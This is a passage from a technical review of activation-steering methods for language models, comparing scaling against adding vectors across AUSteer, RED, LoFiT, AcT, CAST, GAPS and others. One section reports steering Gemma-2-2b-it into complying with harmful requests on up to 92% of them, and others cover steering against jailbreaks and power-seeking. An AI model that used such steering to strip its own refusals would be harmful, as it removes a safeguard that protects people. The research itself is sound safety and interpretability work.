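Feng and colleagues also increased the number of edited coordinates on COPA, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

| Coordinates edited | Accuracy on COPA (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8 |
| Fewer than 100 | 82.8 |
| 200 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 |
| 3,000 | 70.6 |
| 5,000 | 70.4 |
| 10,000 | 70.4 |

The benefit is gone at 1,000 coordinates, which is under 1% of the 131,072 available. Scaling all of them also did not beat the unsteered model, even after a long search for good settings. Feng and colleagues conclude that larger sets include columns that favour irrelevant or harmful tokens.

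The top result has an advantage because it is the best of many set sizes below 100, while each of the other rows gives only one size. But the drop from 82.8% to 73.2% is 48 of 500 questions, too many for this advantage to explain fully.

The flat stretch at the end is harder to explain by harmful columns alone. Multiplying 10,000 coordinates by factors of 5 or more and flipping many of their signs should ruin the answers, yet accuracy stays within two questions of the unsteered model. If Feng and colleagues tuned the strength for each row, the best strength for large sets was probably close to zero, so the model was barely steered.

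The number of edited coordinates also can't be the only cause of the decline. On the same task and model, SADI scored 78.80%, better than AUSteer with 200 or 500 coordinates, while scaling at least two whole heads, or 256 numbers. SADI edits a different part of the model, and it also keeps every sign and leaves the direction of each head's output unchanged. AUSteer's flipped signs may do more damage as the set grows. Running the same test with only positive factors would show whether the flipped signs contribute to the decline.

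### Promoting useful coordinates or weakening the rest

In another experiment on LLaMA2, Feng and colleagues left the useful coordinates unchanged and weakened those with the lowest scores. They varied the share of weakened coordinates up to 99.95%, tried scaling factors from 0.05 to 0.99, and reported the best result for each task.

| | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.52 | 70.8 | 50.91 |
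| Weakening low-scoring coordinates | 73.36 | 71.6 | 53.12 |
| AUSteer, feed-forward | 75.57 | 82.8 | 53.28 |

AUSteer did better than weakening on all three tasks, but the gap was large only on COPA. On WinoGrande the gap was two questions, and on BoolQ weakening achieved more than half of AUSteer's gain.

Feng and colleagues call this a comparison of promotion and suppression, and conclude that promotion is consistently better. These words mean something different in the strength rule, where suppression applies to high-scoring coordinates that are lower on good examples. AUSteer itself reverses those coordinates. The experiment weakens coordinates that hardly distinguish good from bad examples, so one would expect a small effect. It doesn't test whether weakening the coordinates that favour wrong answers would work.

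To explain the result, they cite the finding by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward blocks work mainly by promoting tokens. In GPT-2, a token that rose to the top of the model's ranking typically received a strong push from a few neurons. The largest push averaged 8.5, compared with 4.0 for tokens that lost the top place. Tokens that lost the top place received an average push of about zero, so other tokens overtook them without the block pushing them down directly. In the last few layers, however, some neurons pushed the leading token down strongly. Even where a model ordinarily works by promotion, an edit that weakens a harmful contribution can change the answer.

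### Larger models and the need for tuning

AUSteer also works on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, it raised accuracy from 89.54% to 90.67% on BoolQ, from 98.60% to 99.20% on COPA and from 78.14% to 79.95% on WinoGrande. The COPA gain is only three questions, because the unsteered model already got almost all of them right. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the gains on the same tasks were 1.9, 4.4 and 1.2 points. Feng and colleagues did not test SADI or a steering vector on these two models, so the results show that scaling single coordinates still helps at this size, but not whether it helps more than coarser methods.

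The method takes little computing time. On Gemma2, ranking the coordinates for all seven tasks took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and steering lengthened the test run from 53 to 55 minutes. Accuracy with 300 to 500 contrastive pairs was close to accuracy with 1,000. Since the factors are fixed for each task, a user could write them into the weights and avoid the extra running time.

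Finding the settings is harder. Feng and colleagues searched values from 1 to 100 for both the strength and the number of coordinates, separately for each task and model. Across the three main models, the best number of coordinates ranged from 2 to 100 on WinoGrande and from 4 to 100 on SVAMP, one of the maths datasets. Several of the best values were 100, the top of the search range, so the true optimum may be higher. The tasks shared very few of their selected coordinates, so a set chosen for one task is unlikely to work for another.

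Within a task, accuracy depends less on the exact settings. On COPA, it varied by only about 1.5 points for strengths between 20 and 50 and for 64 to 100 coordinates. A quick search on 100 validation questions, which took about five minutes for COPA, gave LLaMA2 an average of 61.03%, close to the 61.34% from the full search. Even with the quick search, AUSteer scored 1.5 points higher on this model than SADI did with a full search.

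## Trained scaling factors and trained shifts

SADI and AUSteer set their scaling factors by fixed rules, and most steering vectors are differences between average activations. When one of these methods beats another, the reason may be how the values were chosen rather than whether the method scales or adds. Training both factors and shifts by gradient descent toward the same goal removes much of this doubt. Gradient descent starts from an edit that does almost nothing, measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, and repeatedly changes the edit a little to reduce this error.

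### One factor or one vector per activation

Stoehr and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each activation vector, at every layer and token position, they trained either a single number $a$ or a whole vector $v$:

$$\text{scaling:}\quad h' = (1 + \beta a)\,h \qquad\qquad \text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \beta v .$$

The first task uses prompts that contain a false fact, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, followed by a question about the capital. In the second, the model has to identify which of two people in a sentence receives a book. A trained edit should favour the correct answer at a strength $\beta$ of 1 and the wrong answer at a strength of −1.

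Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first concerns the effect. Let $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, at strengths 1 and −1. The penalty is the average over prompts of

$$\max(0,\; r - \Delta_+) + \max(0,\; r + \Delta_-),$$

which reaches zero once the edit separates the two logits by at least a margin $r$ in each direction. The second penalty measures side effects, as the distance between the model's token probabilities with and without the edit. The third adds up the absolute values of all the trained numbers, which pushes many of them towards zero and so makes the edit sparse.

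Scaling requires training far fewer numbers than adding vectors. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 coordinates. For a 19-token prompt, scaling uses one factor per token at each layer, or 48 × 19 = 912 numbers. Adding uses a vector in place of each factor, or 912 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 numbers.

For the main comparison, Stoehr and colleagues trained both kinds of edit on the attention and feed-forward outputs of GPT2-Small, with many weightings of the penalties. They then selected the best trade-offs, the runs that no other run beat on one goal without doing worse on another. Each operation accounted for about half of the best trade-offs between effect and side effects, while scaling accounted for about 85% of those between effect and sparsity. Vectors usually had more effect on the training prompts but lost much of it on new ones, a sign of overfitting.

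The 85% depends heavily on how they measured sparsity, which was to count the trained numbers with an absolute value of at least 0.01. A steering vector in GPT2-Small contains 768 numbers, while scaling every attention and feed-forward output in all 12 layers takes only 456 factors for a 19-token prompt. An edit that scales every output can therefore count as sparser than one that adds a single dense vector. Counting the edited activations instead would be fairer to steering vectors.

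The tasks also suit scaling because the model already has both candidate answers, from the prompt or from its own knowledge, so an edit only has to strengthen one and weaken the other. Both tasks are synthetic, and the largest model had 1.5 billion weights. Each factor multiplied a whole vector, so the experiment does not test separate factors for individual coordinates.

### Factors that depend on the activation

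Fixed factors belong to particular token positions, so they cannot transfer to a prompt of a different length. Stoehr and colleagues therefore also trained a version that calculates the factor from the activation itself:

$$a = g \cdot \frac{h}{\|h\|} .$$

The trained vector $g$ is the same for all tokens at a given place in a given layer. The edit strengthens an activation that points along $g$ and weakens one that points the opposite way. The table compares the three edits on the capital-city task in GPT2-Small. Its numbers are values of the first penalty with a margin of zero, so 0 means the edit always produced the intended answer.

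| Edit | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed factor per activation | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| One vector per activation | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Factor calculated from the activation | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

Here fixed factors did much worse than vectors, even on the prompts used for training. All three edits used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. The result is therefore consistent with the tie found across many settings, but it shows that the tie depends on tuning.

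Calculated factors nearly closed the gap, although they too can only stretch, shrink or reverse an activation. The fixed factors therefore did worse because they could not vary with an activation's content, not because of this restriction. The calculated factors also required training far more numbers, 18,432 for the 24 places in GPT2-Small, which may explain part of their success.

### Training with only one of the two operations

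IA3 trains factors for single coordinates and no shifts. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), which introduced the method, found that scaling every set of activations was unnecessary, so IA3 scales only the attention keys, the attention values and the neurons. On T0-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, the factors amounted to about 0.02% of the model's size. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that they outperformed LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix, although LoRA had 16 times as many numbers to train.

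That result came from training on few examples. *RoSA* (2024) found IA3 competitive on another few-example benchmark but clearly worse than LoRA on school maths, database queries and the ViGGO dataset. The paper suggests that IA3 trains too few parameters for such tasks.

Results from representation editing (RED) cast some doubt on that explanation. RED, described in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), trains both a scaling factor and a shift for every coordinate of each feed-forward block's output. On RoBERTa-large, an older model for classifying text, RED scored 87.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while IA3 scored 86.9 with three times as many trained numbers. The shifts, which IA3 lacks, may explain RED's higher score, but the two methods also edit different activations.

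RED uses the same factors and shifts for every token of every text. *ReFT* (2024) therefore classes it as a kind of adapter, a small trained module inserted into a model. In LLaMA2-7B, RED trains 262,144 numbers. An AI judge preferred the RED-trained model's answers to reference answers 81.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for full fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues then trained RED without its factors and without its shifts, on three of the GLUE tasks.

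| Version of RED | MRPC | CoLA | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors and shifts | 90.3 | 68.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Shifts only | 89.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Factors only | 75.8 | 46.9 | 87.2 | 70.0 |

Removing the factors lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, while removing the shifts lowered them by 12.4. But almost all of the larger drop comes from MRPC and CoLA. On QQP, the two reduced versions differ by only 0.4 points.

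QQP has many more training examples than the other two, so factors may simply need longer to train. If $L$ is the error, $s_i$ the factor and $b_i$ the shift for coordinate $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h'_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'_i} .$$

The slope for the scaling factor is proportional to the activation $h_i$, so it is small when the activation is near zero, and its sign can change from text to text even when every text needs the same correction. Some training algorithms compensate for small slopes, but none can compensate for a changing sign. Training the factors-only version for longer on MRPC and CoLA would show how much of its deficit is permanent.

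The other results by Wu and colleagues are consistent with shifts having a smaller advantage over scaling, or none. BitFit, which trains only the shifts already built into a model, averaged 82.3 on GLUE with RoBERTa-base. IA3, which trains fewer parameters than BitFit, averaged 83.1, and RED averaged 84.3. These methods act in different places in the model, so comparing them separates the effects of scaling and shifting less cleanly than the ablation does.

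### Separate gates for the factor and the shift

A designer who trains both operations can also let the training decide where to use each. Joint localization and activation editing (JoLA), from Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, edits the output $z$ of each attention head as follows:

$$z' = (1 + g_1 u)\odot z + g_2\, b .$$

For each coordinate, the vector $u$ contains a change to the scaling factor and the vector $b$ contains a shift. The gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and a gate at zero switches off its operation for that head. During training, the gates vary randomly, and a penalty on the expected number of nonzero gates pushes those that contribute little to zero. After training, each gate has a fixed value that does not depend on the input.

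Lai and colleagues tested the method with 200 training examples per task, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In an ablation they ran before designing it, shifts consistently improved performance more than scaling factors did. They suggest that scaling may distort activations because it changes them uniformly. This explanation seems doubtful for this method, because $u$ allows a different factor for every coordinate.

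Other ablations show that the choice of heads also matters. Training without gates gave worse results, as did sharing one gate between both operations in each head. The second result suggests that some heads benefit from only one of the operations, or from each to a different degree.

On eight tests of everyday reasoning, JoLA raised Llama's average accuracy from 53.7% to 70.6%, compared with 66.6% for LoRA and 46.2% for RED. Lai and colleagues averaged each competing method's results over five settings, including poor ones, which probably exaggerates JoLA's lead. RED scored below the unedited model, but this is better evidence of its sensitivity to settings than of how well combining factors with shifts works.

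### Factors for finding heads, shifts for editing them

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) first trains a factor for every coordinate of every head's output, with a penalty that keeps most factors near 1. It ranks the heads by how far their factors moved from 1 and selects the top few. In the second step, it discards the factors and trains only a shift for each selected head.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 2-7B with 32 edited heads, about 3% of the total. In MQuAKE, the model must reason from an imagined change to a fact, and in CLUTRR it must infer family relationships.

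| Heads and shifts | TruthfulQA, MC1 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 |
| ITI's heads, ITI's computed shifts | 33.4 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| ITI's heads, trained shifts | 57.1 | 73.8 | 86.7 |
| Random heads, trained shifts | 46.6 | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Heads with the largest trained shifts, then retrained | 52.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Heads with the largest trained factors, trained shifts (LoFiT) | 58.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 |

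Most of the gain over ITI comes from training the shifts. With the heads ITI selects, trained shifts raised accuracy by nearly 24 points on TruthfulQA and by 39 on MQuAKE. Choosing heads by their scaling factors instead added one point on TruthfulQA and three on CLUTRR, but slightly lowered accuracy on MQuAKE.

Across three models and three tasks, choosing attention heads by their trained scaling factors gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 69.9% when choosing them by their trained shifts and 69.4% when choosing them at random. More than half of the lead over shifts comes from one case, TruthfulQA on Llama 2-13B, where accuracy was 56.7% with factors and 40.1% with shifts.

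Yin and colleagues suspect that training shifts in the first step leads to overfitting, because a shift edits a head's output directly while a factor can only amplify or suppress the existing output. The two may therefore measure different things. A factor moves far from 1 only if changing the strength of the head's existing output helps with the task. A shift can grow large even in a head whose own output is irrelevant, because the shift still reaches the hidden state through that head. The good results with random heads support this.

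Every version in LoFiT's head-selection test ended with shifts, so the test does not show that shifts make the better final edit. A hint comes from a comparison with RED, which in this test trained factors and shifts for all heads, whereas LoFiT trained shifts for 10% of them. Averaged over the three models on the same tasks, LoFiT scored 75.2% and RED 74.7%, so leaving out the factors and most of the heads did not lower the average score.

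Trained shifts can also preserve other abilities. Llama 2-7B-Chat scored 40.3% on MMLU before training and 40.5% after LoFiT training on TruthfulQA. ITI lowered the score to 37.3%, and RED lowered it to 35.4%. Adding a vector therefore does not inevitably cause the large losses in ability seen with computed steering vectors.

### Matching one set of activations to another

Activation transport (AcT) fits a factor and a shift for each coordinate without needing a correct answer for every example. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, start from two sets of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, which need not form pairs. For each text they average the coordinate over all tokens. They then sort the values from each set, match the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line:

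$$\min_{s,\,b}\; \sum_i \left(y_{(i)} - s\,x_{(i)} - b\right)^2 .$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the sorted values from the unwanted and the wanted texts. The solution is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (x_{(i)} - \bar x)(y_{(i)} - \bar y)}{\sum_i (x_{(i)} - \bar x)^2}, \qquad b = \bar y - s\,\bar x .$$

The published formula has the spread of the $y$ values in the denominator of $s$. This looks like a misprint, because that value of $s$ would not minimise the sum.

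Suppose a coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on unwanted texts, and 5, 7 and 9 on wanted ones. AcT finds a factor of 2 and a shift of 3, which turn the first set exactly into the second. Adding the difference of means, 5, gives 6, 7 and 8, which have the right average but too little spread. AcT fits the layers one after another, using activations that already reflect the edits to earlier layers.

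To test the effect of the scaling factor, Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a version with the factor fixed at 1. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations and accuracy on TruthfulQA's MC1 questions.

| | Toxic (%), Gemma2-2B | Toxic (%), Llama3-8B | MC1 (%), Gemma2-2B | MC1 (%), Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.17 | 5.80 | 21.05 | 25.46 |
| Shift only | 0.54 | 1.38 | 25.07 | 32.88 |
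| Factor and shift | 0.56 | 1.35 | 26.00 | 33.22 |

The scaling factor made no real difference to toxicity and added less than a point on TruthfulQA. It was more useful for setting the strength. In tests of making Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept, the full method worked best at about the strength its theory predicts, while the version with only a shift needed about 2.5 times that strength.

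The same experiments included AURA, which only scales activations, weakening each neuron according to how well it separates toxic from non-toxic text. AURA lowered toxicity to 2.12% on Gemma2-2B and 1.90% on Llama3-8B, a smaller reduction than with either version of AcT, and hardly changed the TruthfulQA scores. But Gemma2-2B's MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points with AURA, compared with 1.5 for AcT's shift alone and 1.8 for the full AcT method.

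LinEAS fits the same kind of factors and shifts by gradient descent, in all layers at once. It minimises the total distance between the sorted values over all coordinates and layers (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*). Training took about nine minutes with 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, compared with 16 seconds for AcT. Averaged over four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, toxic continuations fell from 3.8% to 1.5% with LinEAS, 1.9% with AcT and 2.2% with ITI. LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by at most one point. It edited different activations from AcT in this test, so joint training may not explain the whole difference.

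A penalty on $|s_i - 1|$ and $|b_i|$ makes LinEAS leave most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of them reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, with less damage to perplexity and MMLU. The benefit of a sparse edit therefore does not depend on a hand-made ranking such as SADI's or AUSteer's. However, the experiment cannot show whether the factors or the shifts reduced toxicity, because it has no version that trains only one of them.

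Factors also complicate the combination of two edits. Applying one after the other gives

$$s_2 \odot (s_1 \odot h + b_1) + b_2 = s_2 \odot s_1 \odot h + s_2 \odot b_1 + b_2 ,$$

so the second edit rescales the first one's shift, and the order matters. Shifts alone would simply add up. When the researchers combined edits for two concepts, such as "elephant" and "football", both appeared in only 1.3% of sentences with AcT and in 19% with sparse LinEAS.

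A fixed factor and shift change the activations for every text, whether or not it needs steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a trained strength that depends on the activation. When the training rewarded only movement towards the wanted activations, the strength stayed close to 1 everywhere, which is nearly the same as ordinary LinEAS. The training therefore also needs a penalty for changing activations that should stay as they are.

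### Why the training-free results differ

In the training-free ablations of SADI and AUSteer, multiplying activations worked better than adding to them. With training, shifts contributed more than scaling factors in RED and JoLA, and scaling factors improved AcT only slightly.

The most likely reason is that a difference of means is often a poor shift. ITI's heads became far more useful when Yin and colleagues trained the shifts, even though they had already tuned ITI's strength. Scaling reuses the head's own output, so it depends less on a good estimate of the direction. Training the shifts also gives them a good direction, which removes much of scaling's advantage.

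The tasks may also matter, because a constant shift suits tasks where every input needs the same change. Yin and colleagues multiplied some of their trained shifts by the vocabulary matrix, and several of the shifts trained on CLUTRR promoted words such as "brother", "sister" and "uncle". Every answer in CLUTRR is a family relationship, so promoting these words can help with any question.

The prompts in a task also all need answers in the same form. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42.0% on BoolQ and 43.9% on WinoGrande. Guessing would give about 50% on either, so many of the model's answers were probably in the wrong form, which a constant shift can correct.

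The amount of training data explains less. IA3's results suggest that scaling factors do relatively well with few examples, and Stoehr and colleagues' vectors overfitted. But LoFiT's shifts were trained successfully on at most 500 examples, and JoLA's shifts contributed more than its factors with 200. Training both operations on the same heads and scoring only answers in the expected form would separate the effect of a better direction from that of a better format.

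## Adding a vector to selected coordinates only

SADI and AUSteer multiply only some activations, but one can also add a steering vector to selected coordinates. The mask that selects them can be the same for every text, or a gate can select them during the run.

### Fixed masks

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, built a steering vector for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU by subtracting the average activation on questions that Gemma-2-2b-it got wrong from the average on questions it got right. They then made a masked version that kept only the coordinates with the largest average magnitude in the model's hidden states on texts from that subject. Adding the whole vector raised accuracy by 1.51 points on average, and adding the masked one raised it by 3.09. The masked vector did better in 34 subjects and worse in five. However, each subject had only 50 test questions, and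 Roh and colleagues report the best result over all settings. The masked vector has one more setting to vary, the number of coordinates kept, so it had more chances to score well by luck.

They also steered the model towards complying with harmful requests. A vector masked to 13% of the coordinates succeeded on up to 92% of requests, compared with 84% for the whole vector and less than 60% for a random mask of the same size. Large coordinates often differ most between the two sets of examples, so the magnitude mask probably keeps much more of the vector's length than a random mask.

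CAS-BiPO trains the vector and the mask together. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, use questions with one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. Let $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ be the changes that the edit makes to the log-probabilities of these two answers. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

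where $\beta$ is a constant. In a random half of the training steps, the edit has the opposite sign and training rewards the other answer, so that subtracting the vector suppresses the behaviour. A further penalty on the mask's values should push most of them towards zero. After training, a threshold turns each value into 0 or 1.

The table compares the result with BiPO, which trains a vector without a mask. An AI judge scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4.

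| | Whole vector (BiPO) | Masked vector (CAS-BiPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Seeking wealth | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Harmful requests that succeed, when steering against them (%) | 0 | 1.7–2.3 |

The masked vector is almost as effective as the whole vector, though it was better at suppressing wealth-seeking, with a score of 1.12 to 1.14 after subtraction compared with 1.40. Doan and colleagues did not measure the effect on other abilities, so it is unclear whether the mask protects them.

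The masks kept more coordinates than the 10–30% that Doan and colleagues give in their abstract, which was the target range. They kept 32% to 34% for power-seeking, whatever the target, and 43% to 45% for hallucination and harmful requests. The penalty may be the reason. In the published formula, it changes sign with the edit, so it rewards a larger mask in half of the steps and averages out to zero.

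Doan and colleagues also report that one mask with 27% of the coordinates captured 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. This is weak evidence that those coordinates control the behaviour, because the running sum carries the added numbers straight into the next layer, so the edited coordinates would change most whether or not they controlled it. The published averages, a change of 0.0381 inside the mask and 0.0174 over all coordinates, also imply that the mask captured only about 58% of the change.

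### Gates on whole tokens

A fixed mask limits where the vector acts but still adds it to every text. Conditional activation steering (CAST) instead decides whether to add the vector at all. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which they compute from prompts that should and should not trigger the edit:

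$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v .$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ returns 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. A search on training prompts finds the threshold, the layer and the side that triggers steering.

On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, CAST raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding the same refusal vector without the gate increased refusals of both kinds of prompt.

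DSAS, the method in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaces the switch with a strength between 0 and 1. In its basic version, a simple classifier in each layer estimates how likely a hidden state is to come from unwanted text:

$$g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v .$$

The weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ come from the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The gate can also control other methods, such as LinEAS, by mixing the edited activation with the original one.

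Because stronger edits do more damage, the DSAS experiments include a comparison that limits how much capability each method can lose. For each method, the researchers report the lowest toxicity at any strength that raises perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowers the MMLU score by at most 3%. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity was 18.53% without steering, 4.51% with CAA alone, and 3.48% with CAA and the DSAS gate. Adding the gate to LinEAS lowered toxicity from 6.50% to 2.26%.

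Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, show how much a gate can matter when the edit is strong. They steered Qwen2.5-7B to resist attempts to bypass its safety training. Steering without a gate cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 97% to 34%, while steering with a gate left it at 95%. The model resisted 97% of attacks of one kind with or without the gate. "Fine-grained" in their title means that the method builds a separate vector for each query, but it adds that vector to every coordinate rather than to selected ones.

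### How GAPS gates each coordinate

GAPS keeps the token gate and adds two gates for each coordinate of the hidden state. Fereidouni and colleagues reason that many coordinates are unrelated to the behaviour, and that others may already have a suitable value when the token gate opens.

The separability gate is fixed before the run. For each coordinate $i$, it uses the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one:

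$$A_i = \Pr(h_i^{\text{unwanted}} > h_i^{\text{wanted}}).$$

This is the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. A value of 0.5 means no separation, while 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation. Like AUSteer's count, it ignores the size of the differences, but it does not require matched pairs. The gate keeps a coordinate if

$$\left|A_i - \tfrac12\right| > 7\sigma_0, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_u + N_w + 1}{12\,N_u N_w}},$$

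where $N_u$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of unwanted and wanted examples, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation that $A_i$ would have by chance alone.

With 700 examples of each kind, a coordinate passes if its AUROC is below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000, the number Fereidouni and colleagues used for toxicity, the cutoffs are 0.46 and 0.54. Weaker coordinates pass as the number of examples grows, because the rule tests whether a difference is real rather than how large it is.

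The posterior gate works during the run. It treats the coordinate's values on each kind of text as a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and compares how well the two distributions explain the current value $x$. Assuming that both kinds of text are equally likely beforehand, it opens if

$$-\frac{(x-\mu_u)^2}{2s_u^2} - \log s_u \;>\; -\frac{(x-\mu_w)^2}{2s_w^2} - \log s_w .$$

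The full edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v ,$$

where $g$ is the token gate from CAST or DSAS, and the two masks hold a one for each coordinate whose gate is open. The extra arithmetic is small, about as much per coordinate as adding the vector itself.

Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Its AUROC is 0.92, so it passes the separability gate. The steering vector's value for it is 0 − 2 = −2. If the coordinate is currently at 1.8, the probability that this value came from the toxic distribution is 83%, so the gate opens. With a strength of 1 and an open token gate, the value becomes −0.2. If the coordinate is at 0.3, the probability is only 20% and GAPS leaves it unchanged. Ordinary whole-vector steering would move it to −1.7, further from the non-toxic average.

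The assumption of normal distributions comes from *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which studied hidden-state coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B on texts sorted by topic, sentiment or emotion. In each of five datasets, the values of at least 91% of the coordinates were close to normally distributed within each category.

Even so, a single coordinate can be a poor detector. If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, the gate of a coordinate with an AUROC of 0.54 opens on 53% of toxic examples and 47% of non-toxic ones. The token gate can be much more accurate because it can use all coordinates at once.

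Unequal spreads can also make the gate open on the wrong side. If the toxic values in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the gate would open above 1.24 but also below −2.57, because extreme values on both sides are more likely under the wider distribution. GAPS would then move a coordinate from −3 to −5, away from both averages. Only about 1% of toxic examples would fall below −2.57, so such errors should be rare.

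### Toxicity and concept removal at a fixed budget

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS in layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. For toxicity, each model wrote ten continuations to each of 500 toxic prompts, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. For concept removal, they steered the models away from seven concepts, such as "football" and "balloon", and an AI judge checked 1,000 continuations per concept. They used the same 5% and 3% limits as the DSAS experiments and measured MMLU performance by the average probability of the correct answer.

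| | Toxic (%), Gemma-3 | Toxic (%), Qwen-3 | Concept mentions (% of unsteered), Gemma-3 | Concept mentions (% of unsteered), Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS and separability gate | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| DSAS and posterior gate | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| DSAS and both gates (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

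On Gemma-3, 176 of the 5,000 continuations were toxic with DSAS, 63 with the posterior gate added, and 24 with both gates. These differences are too large to be noise. On Qwen-3, the posterior gate again cut toxicity by more than half compared with DSAS alone, but adding the separability gate did not help. With both gates, 116 continuations were toxic, compared with 93 with the posterior gate alone, a difference that could be chance.

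The gains in concept removal were smaller, especially on Qwen-3, where GAPS lowered mentions by only seven points more than DSAS did. More than half of the original mentions remained in each model. The pattern was similar with CAST as the token gate. Adding both gates lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 2.14% on Gemma-3 and from 3.56% to 2.12% on Qwen-3.

The budget is an upper limit, so the methods can still differ in perplexity. On Gemma-3, perplexity was 16.54 with both gates and 15.29 with only the posterior gate, compared with 16.06 without steering. Part of the drop from 1.26% to 0.48% may therefore reflect a stronger edit that used more of the budget. Fereidouni and colleagues also chose the separability threshold of seven standard deviations on the same test, but every threshold from five to nine gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so tuning explains little of the gain.

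A more serious limitation is that the budget covers only Wikipedia text and exam questions, where the token gate should be mostly closed, so it doesn't measure the quality of the continuations that GAPS steers. If steering turned a toxic continuation into nonsense, the classifier would probably count it as a success, and the budget would be unaffected.

The experiments also include a simpler live gate, based on work by Haider and colleagues, which opens when a coordinate lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its average on unwanted text. In the example above, that range runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so this gate would also edit the harmless value of 0.3. The posterior gate did better in all eight combinations of model, task and token gate, so it helps to compare both distributions rather than only check whether a value is typical of unwanted text.

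Every gated version in these tests also uses CAST or DSAS, so the results show that coordinate gates improve a token gate, but not how well they would work alone.

### Following the size of an activation or the presence of a behaviour

GAPS and element-wise scaling adapt the edit to the text in different ways. The table shows three edits to the coordinate from the example, which averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text. The strength is 1, the token gate is open, and scaling multiplies the coordinate by 0.5.

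| Current value | After adding −2 always | After adding −2 behind the posterior gate | After scaling by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |

Scaling works well here because the wanted average happens to be zero, so the edit shrinks as the coordinate approaches a good value. If the unwanted and wanted averages were 5 and 3 instead, scaling would halve a harmless value of 3.3 to 1.65. The posterior gate would still leave that value alone because it compares values with the two averages, not with zero. The gate therefore avoids the sign problem that SADI and AUSteer have.

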